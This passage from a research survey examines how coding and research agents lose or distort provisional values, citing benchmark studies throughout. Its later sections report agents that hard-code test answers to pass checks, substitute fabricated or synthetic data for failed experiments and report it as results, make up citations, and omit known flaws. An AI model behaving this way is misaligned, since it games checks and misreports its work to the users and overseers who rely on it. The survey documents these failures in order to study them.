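Rules fare worse, because they often exist only in the conversation. The ProgramBench prompt contains three rules: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of them (about 31%), and the tenth left out 1.93.

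Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, even though the summary prompt called for constraints that should persist. The prompt also called for important technical decisions and the reasons for them. Whether a value is provisional or settled would belong there, but the study counted only the rules.

Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between users and coding agents. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An instruction such as "keep 30 for now and check with me before release" is about how to work, so it seems more likely to be lost than the value 30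 itself.

One category covers exact values that the user had specified, such as timeouts and port numbers. These are settled values, and 42 of them came up again later in the sessions. The agents violated 8 of the 37 that the summary had kept and 2 of the 5 that it had dropped. The numbers are small and a model did the judging, but keeping a settled value in the summary does not seem to guarantee that agents will follow it.

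It is less clear how much harm comes from losing these rules. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that left it out and 0.3% of those that kept it, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 committed most of its violations before its first compaction.

These rules all remained in force. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) comes closer to testing information that changes. Under repeated compaction, its test model retained 36.3% of procedural corrections, compared with 62.0% of general knowledge. The lower retention of corrections is a problem for provisional values, because a user's correction is often what turns a guess into a settled value.

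### How "probably 30" turns into "30"

Suppose the agent notes during the shop session that the rate service takes "probably 30 seconds at most, not checked". When the context fills up, the model has to shorten its notes. It can drop "probably" and "not checked" without losing anything it needs for the next piece of code, so the summary reads "timeout: 30 seconds". The model will write its next summary from this one, so it can't recover the dropped words. If the agent later opens `currency.py` to check the value, it will find the 30 it wrote there from its own guess, which will look like confirmation.

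Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, measured this kind of loss for general claims rather than values in code. Kwon wrote 60 doubtful claims in two forms, one with the doubt in brackets after the claim, as in "(unconfirmed)", and the other with the doubt in a labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then compressed each claim together with other notes. A separate model call, given only the compressed text, classified whether it presented the claim as fact, presented it as doubtful or left it out. The table shows the results when Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fit eight notes into 25 words.

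| Result after compression | Doubt in brackets | Doubt in a labelled field |
|---|---|---|
| Claim still marked as doubtful | 21% | 44% |
| Claim stored as plain fact | 28% | 11% |
| Claim left out | 52% | 45% |

In this setting, the model turned "probably 30" into "30" more than a quarter of the time when the doubt was in brackets. When Kwon combined this limit with an even tighter one of 12 words, the label helped by about 15 percentage points on both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. A longer bracketed remark did not help. Some proposed formats for an agent's notes go further and store facts and hypotheses separately.

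A coding harness allows much longer summaries than this. With looser limits, the strongest model in Kwon's early tests kept every doubt in both forms, so 28% is probably too high for a single compaction. But a long session goes through many compactions, and small changes can add up. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) followed medical reports through repeated paraphrasing. In one report, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present".

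Open questions get lost in the same way. In Lin and colleagues' conversations, 62.5% of the summaries made an unresolved request look settled. Models that worked from summaries succeeded slightly more often than models with the full history (48.7% against 43.2%), but kept more of the interpretation the user had rejected. They kept even more when they had to maintain an explicit record of the task's current state. That record held only one state, which forced the model to choose an interpretation before the user had. A list of values in a coding project could have the same effect if it doesn't show whether anyone has confirmed each value.

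#### Whether the lost doubt matters

An earlier paper, *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), tested what agents do with such notes. Five models had to grant or refuse requests from a user called Alice, guided only by a note about her access rights, which was always false. When the note read "Alice's clearance is admin", every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it read "Alice is probably an admin", the two Claude models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. When the note described the claim as recorded but never verified, no model granted more than 1%.

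So these agents did act on the difference between a doubtful value and a firm one, but only if the sentence itself preserved it. In a related test, Kwon left the note as a flat statement and added an "unverified" label. This helped some models, but GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-72B made as many wrong grants as without it. A label may therefore survive compression better than a remark in the text but have less effect on what the agent does. Testing this would take a combined experiment, because the two papers used different labels and mostly different models.

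A stronger warning didn't solve the problem either. When Kwon told the models not to trust the note, they stopped wrongly granting requests, but they also referred every request to a human even when the note was correct. That is no better than a coding agent that reconsiders every constant in the code. A second source worked: the three models tested with a reliable staff directory to check against made the right decision every time.

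### Notes that were true when someone wrote them

The earlier experiments in this line began with a doubtful claim or an open question. Kwon also tested a fact that was true and then changed, using sessions in which Alice was an administrator and later lost that role. The notes came from mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts.

When Alice lost her administrator role within the same conversation, mem0 and LangMem both updated their notes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When she lost it outside that conversation, both kept an unqualified note that she was an administrator, with no indication of how old the note was. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

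#### Which notes an agent checks

An agent could avoid relying on outdated notes by tracing each one back to its source, but with a hundred notes it will not check them all. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests which notes an agent chooses to check. The agent inherits six one-line notes about a business, each linked to the record behind it, and can open two of those records before making a decision. One note is a warning against repeating a discount that had hurt customer retention. In some episodes, a newer record has withdrawn the warning, and an agent that opens the old record is also shown the newer one. Then a competitor cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting.

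The six models, all recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, opened the record behind the warning in 20.1% of episodes. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning in the note with neutral text, the models opened it in 66.9%.

The main comparison used 150 episodes in each arm, all with an out-of-date warning. When the agents chose both records to check themselves, their decision matched the current record in 34 episodes. Replacing one of their choices with the record behind the warning raised this to 145, a gain of 74 percentage points with the same number of checks. The gain was almost the same in a repeat with new wordings and in a corrected version of a second scenario about choosing a supplier. Ten further models gained 62 points.

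The agents decided correctly in all 32 episodes where they had chosen on their own to open the record containing the correction. When they failed, it was because they had used their checks elsewhere. With four checks instead of two, they opened that record 88.7% of the time.

Nakayashiki also tested two simple remedies. Showing the date of the latest record beside each note did not lead agents to the note that mattered. A one-sentence rule to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the options did lead them to it, and raised correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150 in a setup with three such notes. But the outdated limit in that setup happened to concern the tempting option, so agents following the rule might miss an outdated limit somewhere less obvious.

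For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a saved note such as "never raise the timeout above 30, the service blocks clients that do". The limit was settled when someone wrote the note, and the firm wording gives the agent little reason to check it again. The experiment doesn't show that an agent would check a flat "30" less often than "probably 30", because it varied whether the note contained a warning, not how certain the note sounded.

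#### Changes that nobody announces

In Nakayashiki's archive, a newer record explicitly withdrew the old one. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for changes that the agent has to infer. For example, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message does not contradict the first, but an assistant that still recommends a cycling route has missed that the user probably can't cycle at the moment.

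The benchmark contains 400 such scenarios from everyday life, in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each one comes with three queries:

1. **A direct question.** Does the user still cycle to work?
2. **A query with a false premise.** Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance?
3. **An ordinary request.** Can you suggest a commute for this week?

The best system tested got 55.2% right overall. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Chao and colleagues report that systems often retrieved the newer message but failed to act on it, and tended to accept outdated premises in queries. A coding agent can face the same problem if a user asks it to "add a retry after the 30-second limit" when that limit no longer applies.

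*STALE* also separates two kinds of change. In one, the new message concerns the same fact, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other, a change in one fact undermines a different one, as with the leg and the bicycle. Code has many dependencies of the second kind. If the shop switches to another exchange-rate provider, nobody may mention the timeout, but the settled value of 30 becomes provisional again because the user chose it for the old provider.

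#### Outdated records in coding sessions

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in real coding work. The researchers had a model search 100 SWE-chat sessions for chains of events in which the agent relied on an earlier fact, evidence showed that the fact no longer applied, and something visibly went wrong. The model proposed 60 chains, and the researchers kept 40 after checking the cited messages and their order. They call these candidates, and some sessions may contain more than one, so the audit does not show that 40% of sessions go wrong in this way. It does suggest that the problem also occurs outside artificial tests.

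Their remedy is a program that examines an agent's stored records before it acts. Let *T* be the task, *S* the records the agent has retrieved and *P(T, S)* the action it proposes. For each record *r*, the program removes or changes only that record, which gives a new set *I_r(S)*, and asks the agent to plan again. The record is *decision-critical* if

P(T, I_r(S)) ≠ P(T, S)

A record is decision-critical if the agent would have acted differently without it. This narrows the search to records that matter for the action at hand. In one example, an agent is about to overwrite the history of a shared branch because its notes list the branch as unprotected. That note is decision-critical because the agent would open a pull request instead if the branch were listed as protected.

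The program then checks whether each such record is still valid. It looks up anything a machine can observe, such as the branch's settings, and asks the developer about anything that depends on their intentions. It saves the corrected record for later sessions, and the agent makes a new plan. On 150 test cases with corrupted records, agents with this program behaved correctly 93.3% of the time, compared with 38.7% without it.

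Peng and colleagues count a record as defective if its value is wrong or does not apply to the current task. This includes facts that have changed and guesses that were wrong from the start. But a guessed timeout that happens to be right counts as valid, even if nobody has confirmed it. The method is useful for finding wrong values that affect an action, but it does not track whether a value is provisional or settled.

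### Instruction files that fall behind the code

A harness loads standing instructions at the start of each session, usually from a file called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, so an outdated line there can mislead one session after another. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) uses three such lines from active open-source projects. Each was correct until the code changed, so these are cases of settled information that has expired, not guesses.

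The researchers put small bugs into the code and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix them. Each of the 22 tasks came in three versions, with the outdated line left in, corrected or removed. There were 732 runs in total. The table shows how often the agents used the old path when the outdated line was left in.

| Project | Outdated line | Runs that used the old path |
|---|---|---|
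| pyflow | A command for running tests that are now in another folder | 78 of 80 |
| aghub | Steps for adding a component, with a folder that has moved | 55 of 80 |
| cog | The location of a file that has been replaced | 0 of 84 |

The agents followed a line when the task led them to it. Every fix in pyflow ends with running the tests, so the agents almost always used the command. None of the cog tasks required the missing file, and no agent looked for it. In aghub, nearly every run went to the old folder when the bug report described only the general area. When the report named the faulty function, Haiku went to the old folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20.

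With the corrected line, no agent used an old path. Removing the line was less reliable, because in 20 of 80 aghub runs the agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

The agent used an old path in 133 runs, but cited the instruction file beforehand in only 2 of them. It found the right place in 130, usually within a few steps. But only 21 of the final reports mentioned the mismatch, none recommended correcting the file, and no agent corrected it, so the next session would start with the same wrong line.

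Sonnet seems to have been more likely to report the problem when it came up late in the task. In pyflow, when the bug report named the function, Sonnet usually ran into the missing test folder while checking its fix, and it mentioned the folder in 17 of 20 runs. When the report was vaguer, Sonnet ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned it in none of 20 runs. An agent may similarly be more likely to report a placeholder that interferes with its final check than one it dealt with an hour earlier.

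Almost every run fixed its bug, so a test of the final code would not have revealed any of this. Some checks during the runs used the old test command, which found no tests, but the shell still returned success because of the way the agents had shortened the output. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 pyflow runs with the outdated line, the first check after the fix ran no tests.

An outdated path produces an error that the agent can notice, but an outdated tax rate or coding convention does not. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and Wu in which the instruction file prescribed one coding style while the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of the scored choices, until the researchers added a sentence telling them to prioritize the existing code.

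## Coding benchmarks: what temporary material survives in submitted patches

An agent fixing a bug usually produces temporary material, such as a script that reproduces the bug, print statements and experimental changes. Coding benchmarks let researchers check how much of this material remains in the submitted patch.

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code, then submits a *patch*, a set of proposed code changes. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent normally hasn't seen. Researchers often use either SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human engineers have checked, or SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300.

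### Tracing leftovers to the step that wrote them

Agents mostly do clean up after debugging. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. All the main runs used GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line. Of these runs, 6,728 solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 932 solved tasks from DeepSWE, which has longer jobs in five programming languages. The method has four steps:

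1. **Replay the run.** The researchers repeat the agent's edits on the original files and record which step last wrote each line.
2. **Split the patch into units.** A unit is a block of neighbouring changed lines, or a whole new file.
3. **Label the step behind each unit.** Simple rules or a language model decide whether the agent was debugging, writing the fix, revising it or cleaning up.
4. **Undo each unit on its own and rerun the benchmark's tests.** If the tests still pass, the unit counts as unneeded.

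The paper illustrates this with an invented bug in which `parse_date("")` raises an error instead of returning nothing. While investigating, the agent adds a type check and a logging line. It then writes the fix, renames a variable and deletes the script it used to reproduce the bug. The patch has four units, and the tests fail only when the researchers undo the fix. The other three are unneeded, and two of them, the type check and the logging line, came from debugging.

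Little of the unneeded code in real patches came from debugging. The SWE-bench Verified patches contained 3,987 unneeded units of code, of which 154 (3.9%), spread over 55 patches, came from debugging steps. Another 83% came from steps in which the agent wrote the fix, and 11% came from revisions. On DeepSWE the debugging share was 3.7%, although a third of those patches contained at least one unit that the researchers could not trace.

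#### Why most of the leftovers were tests

When the count includes every type of file, debugging steps account for a much larger share of the unneeded units, about a quarter. Of the 4,898 unneeded units written in those steps, 4,676 were changes to test files, which Goel and colleagues describe as regression tests, meaning tests that check whether a fixed bug has come back.

The method can't be used to identify useful tests, because the benchmark restores its own test files before grading, so undoing the agent's tests almost never changes the result. To check whether the tests were worth keeping, the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. Many of the agents' tests probably began as a way to reproduce the original bug and then became a permanent part of the project, which is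 reasonable.

This count warrants caution for two reasons. The paper says the agents wrote these tests before the fix, but in its timing data only 16.7% of the patches with test changes had a surviving test that came before the last needed code edit. The researchers also classified files by name and location, so a forgotten script called `test_bug.py` would count as a test.

#### What the count leaves out

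The 3.9% covers leftover debugging code, which is only one sort of provisional material. In the shop example, the forced dollar currency would appear in this count if the agent had added it while debugging and forgotten it. The other provisional values would not:

- The stand-in exchange rate of 1.10 would count as *needed*, because the test that expects 110 dollars fails without it.
- The guessed timeout would probably count as unneeded, but as part of the fix, because the agent wrote it while building the solution.

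The method also counts code as needed if the agent wrote it as an experiment and the tests turn out to depend on it. In the SWE-bench Verified patches, steps in which the agent was testing a hypothesis left 182 needed units of code and 120 unneeded ones. The data do not show whether the agents decided to keep those experiments or just built on top of them.

Most provisional values that survive are therefore likely to be in the fix itself. On average, 11% of the code units in an agent's SWE-bench Verified patch were not needed to pass the tests, compared with 14% in the human developers' patches for the same tasks. But the tests miss some behavior that the developers wanted, so the researchers also compared how the programs behaved with and without each of these units. In 45% of the cases they could check, the developers' version behaved like the agent's patch without the unit, so the agent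 had added behavior that the developers' fix did not include. Counting untested code as needed when it matched the developers' behavior lowered the unneeded share to 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether models could find the unneeded code themselves. They showed a model its own finished patch, or one by a closely related model, and asked it to justify each change and drop any it could not justify. About two thirds of the code it dropped was unneeded, but it found only 35.5% of the unneeded code. They also tested a program that removed any code not needed to pass the agent's tests and the project's existing tests. It found 67.3% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and about 11% of the shortened patches no longer solved the task.

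### Files left behind when the budget runs out

In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on SWE-bench Lite, with and without an automatically generated description of how the failing program run differs from successful ones. They also counted the patches that contained new files the agent had created for its own use, such as scripts to reproduce the bug. Almost all of these patches came from one agent, SWE-agent.

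| Model running in SWE-agent | Diagnosis included | Patches | Patches with leftover files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 294 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 296 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | No | 110 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Yes | 282 | 206 |

The other four agents left such files in only 3 patches across all their runs.

SWE-agent instructs the model to write a script that reproduces the bug. Before submission, the harness sends the model a request to remove such scripts. But 254 of the 300 runs with Qwen3.5 and the diagnosis ended when they used up their budget, and in that case the harness submits the current files without sending the request. Qwen3.5 therefore never received an instruction to clean up in most of these runs, so the 206 patches don't show that it ignored one.

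The leftovers were test and debugging scripts, and sometimes a written summary of the fix. Counting them raised the median patch size from 8 changed lines to 139. They did not affect whether a patch passed the benchmark. Of the patches from runs that had used up their budget, 129 solved the task.

Qwen3.5 also had a smaller token budget. Each run could cost up to $3, and the researchers priced Qwen3.5 at Haiku's rates but without the discount for text that the service has already processed. That gave Qwen3.5 about three million tokens per run, while Haiku could use several times as many. Qwen3.5's behavior still played some part, since it rarely ended a run on its own in this harness. Without the diagnosis, it also ran out of budget in 223 runs, but 190 of the 300 runs ended with no changes, so fewer patches could contain a leftover script.

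#### Model, harness and prompt

SWE-agent prompts the model to create scratch scripts and later prompts it to remove them, so any run that stops in between leaves them behind. The harness could avoid this by deleting the files itself or by reserving part of the budget for the removal prompt. Mini-SWE-agent, a simpler agent by the same developers, submits nothing when its budget runs out, which keeps scratch files out of the patch but also discards any working fix.

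The choice of model seems to matter more for unneeded code inside the fix. In Goel and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23. When the researchers compared the same models in other harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, the share of needed code changed by less than two percentage points. They did not trace debugging code in those harnesses.

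Goel and colleagues included only patches that solved the task, whereas Smytzek and colleagues counted leftover files in every patch, including those from runs that stopped early. The low rate of debugging leftovers therefore applies to successful patches, and an agent that stops halfway may leave much more behind.

Removing temporary material as agents work would probably help. Goel and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the agent to undo each failed experiment before trying the next idea, but they did not run it, because there was so little debugging code to remove. Its effect on runs that stop early is unknown.

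### Unfilled stubs and silent defaults

In 2023 and 2024, users often complained that models wrote "lazy" code, with a comment like "rest of the function goes here" in place of the missing code. The developer of Aider, an open-source coding tool, built a benchmark to measure this problem. Agents that edit files directly and run tests have less reason to abbreviate this way, but they can still leave a function unfinished.

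Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, set up a situation where this could happen. They took tasks from four benchmarks and removed the bodies of the relevant functions, keeping only their names and signatures. An agent first had to restore the missing code from a description, then solve the original benchmark task on top of either its own version or the human original. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

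Another model compared each restored function with the human version and chose one of ten labels. It had to choose INCOMPLETE if the agent had left at least one of the functions in any of these states:

- an empty body
- an explicit marker such as `raise NotImplementedError`
- an error whose message contains wording such as "TODO", "placeholder" or "finish later"
- a return statement with a comment that puts the work off

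A function that returns a constant counts as INCOMPLETE only if it also has a placeholder comment or similar wording, because returning a constant may be the intended behavior. The table applies this rule to a function that should look up the shop's exchange rate.

| Body of `get_rate()` | INCOMPLETE? |
|---|---|
| `pass` | Yes |
| `raise NotImplementedError` | Yes |
| `return 1.10  # TODO: use live rate` | Yes |
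| `return 1.10` | No |

The last two versions behave identically, and the one without a comment is worse for the user because it gives no warning. Yet only the commented version gets the INCOMPLETE label. The judge might still flag the uncommented version as different from the human code, but under another label. A count of INCOMPLETE functions would therefore mostly measure stubs that the agent had marked or left obviously empty.

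Patel and colleagues give a usable definition of an unfilled stub, but they do not report how often the judge used the label. Any such number would probably be too low, because they kept an agent's restored code only if it passed the project's existing tests. An unfilled stub could remain in the data only if none of those tests depended on it.

It does have results on a less visible problem, which it calls a *silent fallback*. This is code that substitutes a default when something is missing, where the human version would have raised an error. In the shop, an agent might write:

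```python
rate = rates.get("USD", 1.10)
```

This code uses the live dollar rate if the service provides one. It looks finished and even careful, but it still contains the stand-in rate of 1.10 and will use it whenever the service leaves out the dollar.

Agents generally did worse when they built on agent code, with success rates up to 13.1 percentage points lower than on human code. Patel and colleagues looked at the cases where agents succeeded with only one of the two versions. The odds that it was the human version were 1.83 times as high if the agent's version had changed how the code checks inputs, falls back on defaults or handles errors. Traditional measures of code complexity didn't predict the outcome.

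These differences also tended to stay in the code. In 262 examined cases, the agent's restored code differed from the human code in more than style, and only the human version led to success. The second step left the difference unchanged in 85.9% of these cases. A model that reviewed the failures traced 20.6% of them to that difference. The second task did not ask the agent to review the earlier code, so this is not surprising. But a default that nobody chose can easily survive the next change, even when the same model makes that change.

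### Test values copied into programs

An agent that can see the tests might copy the sample order of 100 euros into the shop's own code, because a program that checks for the test's input and returns the expected answer will pass.

In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui gave five fairly small models 148 hard tasks from BigCodeBench. The models wrote each program in a single reply and could not run anything, so they were not working as agents. Some prompts included the tests, and some of those also told the model not to use the tests to write its code. The ranges run from the worst model to the best.

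| What the prompt contained | Tasks solved with one attempt |
|---|---|
| The description only | 15.5–24.4% |
| The description and about half of the tests | 29.1–42.6% |
| The same, with an instruction not to use the tests | 27.0–40.5% |
| The description and all the tests | 37.2–54.7% |
| The same, with an instruction not to use the tests | 37.8–56.8% |

The instruction barely changed the success rates, but it did change the code that some models wrote. With the instruction, Phi-4's programs looked much more like those it wrote without seeing any tests. Yet its success rate fell only from 42.6% to 39.9% with about half of the tests visible, and rose from 54.7% to 56.8% with all of them visible. So the models kept most of the benefit of information they had been told to ignore, even when their code looked less influenced by it.

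Ben Sghaier and colleagues read the programs for more than 30 tasks and found that models mostly used the tests to fill gaps in the description, so most of this benefit probably did not come from copying. One task asked for a program that reads "a given URL or local file", and only the tests showed that local files would come as addresses beginning with `file://`. If the user has approved the tests, an agent has good reason to take such a detail from them rather than guess.

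The paper also gives examples of actual copying, but no rate. One task required an error if the data about countries was missing. The model OpenCoder solved it when half of the tests were visible, but when all of them were visible it wrote `data.get("Countries", {})`, which replaces missing data with an empty collection. The same empty collection appeared as a sample value in one of the additional tests. As a silent fallback, it prevented the required error, so the program failed.

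Agents working on SWE-bench normally cannot see the tests that will grade them, so they have fewer values to copy. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 attempt 100 of these tasks three times each, and analysed 243 failed attempts by hand. The most common problem was choosing the wrong strategy or logic for the fix. The models also tended to rely too heavily on guesses in the bug report. If a user writes that "maybe the timeout is too short", an agent may treat that provisional diagnosis as settled and base the whole fix on it. An analysis of failed attempts cannot find temporary values left in patches that pass the tests.

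#### A check for copied values

One simple way to look for copied values is to list the literals (the numbers and strings written directly in the code) in both the patch and the tests, and see which appear in both. Suppose the shop's tests are:

```python
assert convert(100.00, "USD") == 110.00
assert convert(0, "USD") == 0
```

An agent submits this:

```python
def convert(amount, currency):
    if amount == 100.00 and currency == "USD":
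        return 110.00
    return 0
```

The patch contains the literals 100.00, "USD", 110.00 and 0, all of which also appear in the tests. The matches on "USD" and 0 mean little, since almost any currency converter will contain "USD" and 0 is common in code. The matches on 100.00 and 110.00 are suspicious. A working converter would calculate 110.00, which is an expected answer in the tests. A new test can confirm the problem, since 200 euros at the same rate should give 220 dollars, but this function returns 0.

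Now suppose the agent had submitted this:

```python
def convert(amount, currency):
    return round(amount * 1.10, 2)
```

The literals in this version are 1.10 and 2, and neither appears in the tests, so the check finds nothing. The new test with 200 euros also passes, even though this version uses the stand-in exchange rate. The check can also raise false alarms. If the user says the tax rate is 20%, 0.20 may well appear, correctly, in both the program and its tests. An overlap can suggest that a value came from the tests, but it cannot show whether the value is provisional.

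#### Confirming a suspicion with a new test

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe a system that looks for copied values as part of a broader audit of patches that have passed a benchmark. An agent lists the requirements in the task and looks for parts of the patch that the tests never run. It also checks for hard-coded expected values, special treatment of inputs that appear in the tests, and stubs that look like finished code. For each suspected problem, it writes a new test. Let *R[G]* be the project with the benchmark's reference solution and *R[s]* the project with the agent's patch. A new test *t* counts against the patch only if

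*t* checks a requirement of the task, *t*(*R[G]*) = pass, and *t*(*R[s]*) = fail.

A second agent reviews each test and rejects it if it demands something that the task description does not ask for.

The system found a violated requirement in 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%) from five benchmarks. The patches came from recent models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 34.4% covers every kind of violation, including cases the agent overlooked, so it doesn't measure how often patches contain copied values or stubs.

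In one of the paper's examples, the task was to produce a compressed snapshot of a program's state, and the benchmark's test checked only that one file was smaller than another. The agent's patch cut off the end of the compressed data to make it small enough and included the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". The patch passed even though the file was no longer valid. The comment reads like a note on a workaround, so the agent may have marked the code as temporary and submitted it anyway.

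### Why passing tests cannot show that a value is final

Neither the line of code nor any test can show whether 1.10 is a stand-in or a fixed rate the shop has agreed with its bank, because the program is identical in both cases and every test gives the same result.

Tests can catch wrong values, but they miss many of them. When Goel and colleagues planted bugs in the agents' code, the benchmark's tests caught 77.1% of all the bugs but only 66.3% of those that changed a constant, the lowest rate among the eight types of bug.

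The audit by Yao and colleagues goes further than ordinary tests, but it deliberately does not check guessed values. If the task doesn't specify a timeout and the reference solution uses 60 seconds, a test that requires 60 would be unfair to an agent that chose 30. The reviewing agent should reject that test, so the guessed timeout will pass the audit whether or not the agent disclosed the guess.

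A mock can also be based on a guess about the format of a service's reply. Suppose the tests use a pretend rate service that returns the number 1.10, while the real one returns the text "1.1000 USD". The tests require the shop's code to handle the guessed format, so it passes them all and fails on the first real request.

A benchmark can test for some provisional values if its designers know in advance which ones they are. They could have the mock service return an exchange rate of 1.25 in the final test and check whether the shop's prices change. A program that still contains the stand-in rate would fail. They could also replace the dummy key with a different one at the end and check that the program uses it. This does not work for the guessed timeout, because the designers have no correct value to compare it with. They would have to check whether the agent's closing report mentions the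 guess, which tests of the code do not do.

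## Research benchmarks: stand-in data reported as results

A research agent's main product is a written report, so benchmarks can check whether the agent discloses where the values in it came from.

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a new method predicts exchange rates better than an existing one. While the real data is downloading, the agent makes up a series of rates to test its analysis script. This is good practice, and human researchers do it too. But if the agent is still using the made-up series when it reports that the new method cut the error by 12%, the finding is false. An accurate report depends on the agent keeping track of whether its data is real or made up.

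Simulated data can also be a proper final result when the question is about the simulation, but it is misleading when a report presents it as evidence about the world.

### Placeholder results in 2025

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 research tasks from workshops at three large machine-learning conferences. The agent has to propose an idea, plan a study, run the experiments and write a paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score the work separately, and the benchmark averages their scores. Both judges can also inspect the experiment's code and logs. Ten human experts also reviewed papers, and the model judges' scores were about as close to a human's as two humans' scores were to each other.

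Only ten hand-picked tasks reached the experiment stage, and Claude Code ran all the experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 8 of the 10, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data, so the paper's headline figure of 80% is based on one agent and ten tasks.

In the case that Chen and colleagues traced through the logs, the agent couldn't get its experiment to run, so it generated simulated results and did not report the failure. The prompt included the instruction "Do not use synthetic results or generate any fake data" and a suggestion to use part of a dataset if the whole was too large. A human reviewer had noticed that the scores were unrealistic, while the judge found the problem in the code. Across the tasks, the judge caught more cases than the humans, who mostly read the papers.

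Chen and colleagues also had annotators confirm problems that the judge models had flagged in papers from two complete research systems. Faked results appeared in more than half of the papers from their own system and in almost all of those from AI Scientist V2, which another group built. All of these agents date from the first half of 2025.

### From a failed simulation to a finished file

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reproducing published physics results. In each of the 30 tasks, the agent received a paper and had to produce working code and data files that matched the paper's figures. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every result, so they knew the right answers. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for following instructions and producing the required files but only 21% for the accuracy of the data.

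In several tasks, Qiu and colleagues found made-up data that had come about in the same way:

1. **Plausible code.** The agent writes a simulation that looks like the method in the paper.
2. **A failure.** The simulation crashes, does not settle on an answer or takes too long.
3. **A substitute.** The agent does not find the cause. It fills the output files from a simplified formula, hard-coded values or a curve fitted by hand.
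4. **A finished-looking file.** The output has the right name, columns and format, so the file alone gives little sign that the simulation never produced it.

In code, the substitution can be as small as this invented example:

```python
# First version: calculate the values
corr = simulate(chain, sweeps=10)

# Later version: draw a curve of about the right shape
corr = np.exp(-distance / 4.2)
```

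The 4.2 is a provisional value. A reader of the script could see it and ask where it came from, but the saved file contains only the numbers calculated from it.

In a very similar real case, an agent was asked to simulate a chain of interacting quantum particles with a method that first builds up the chain and then sweeps back and forth along it to improve the answer. The sweep function in the agent's code only repeated the build-up stage. The figure scripts didn't use the simulation's output and instead drew decaying curves from hard-coded constants. Some of the results were wrong by orders of magnitude.

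The instructions prohibited hard-coded output here as well. But Qiu and colleagues do not report how often agents made up data, and we can't infer it from the low accuracy scores, because many agents ran a real calculation and got it wrong. In one nuclear physics task, for example, the agent used a stand-in for the method instead of the data, solving a simpler equation than the paper's. It got the overall binding energies roughly right but missed the energies of individual particles by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the allowed error was 0.5 million.

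### What later agents do

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 runs from August 2026 or earlier. Eight agents each attempted 100 tasks based on published science, 70 of them open-ended. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The prompt for the open-ended tasks told the agent never to "fabricate a plausible-looking number".

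A judge agent running Claude Opus 5 compared each report with the code, data and logs behind it, and sorted the problems into 45 types. The table shows the five most relevant here.

| Problem | Share of all runs | Runs per 100, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a severe flaw in its own review and did not fix it | 82.5% | 60–92 |
| It tested a claim on its own synthetic output or took a similar shortcut | 69.0% | 64–74 |
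| It left out a limitation that undermined the finding | 62.2% | 52–79 |
| It made up a citation or a step in the method | 39.0% | 14–66 |
| It made up results | 15.6% | 3–36 |

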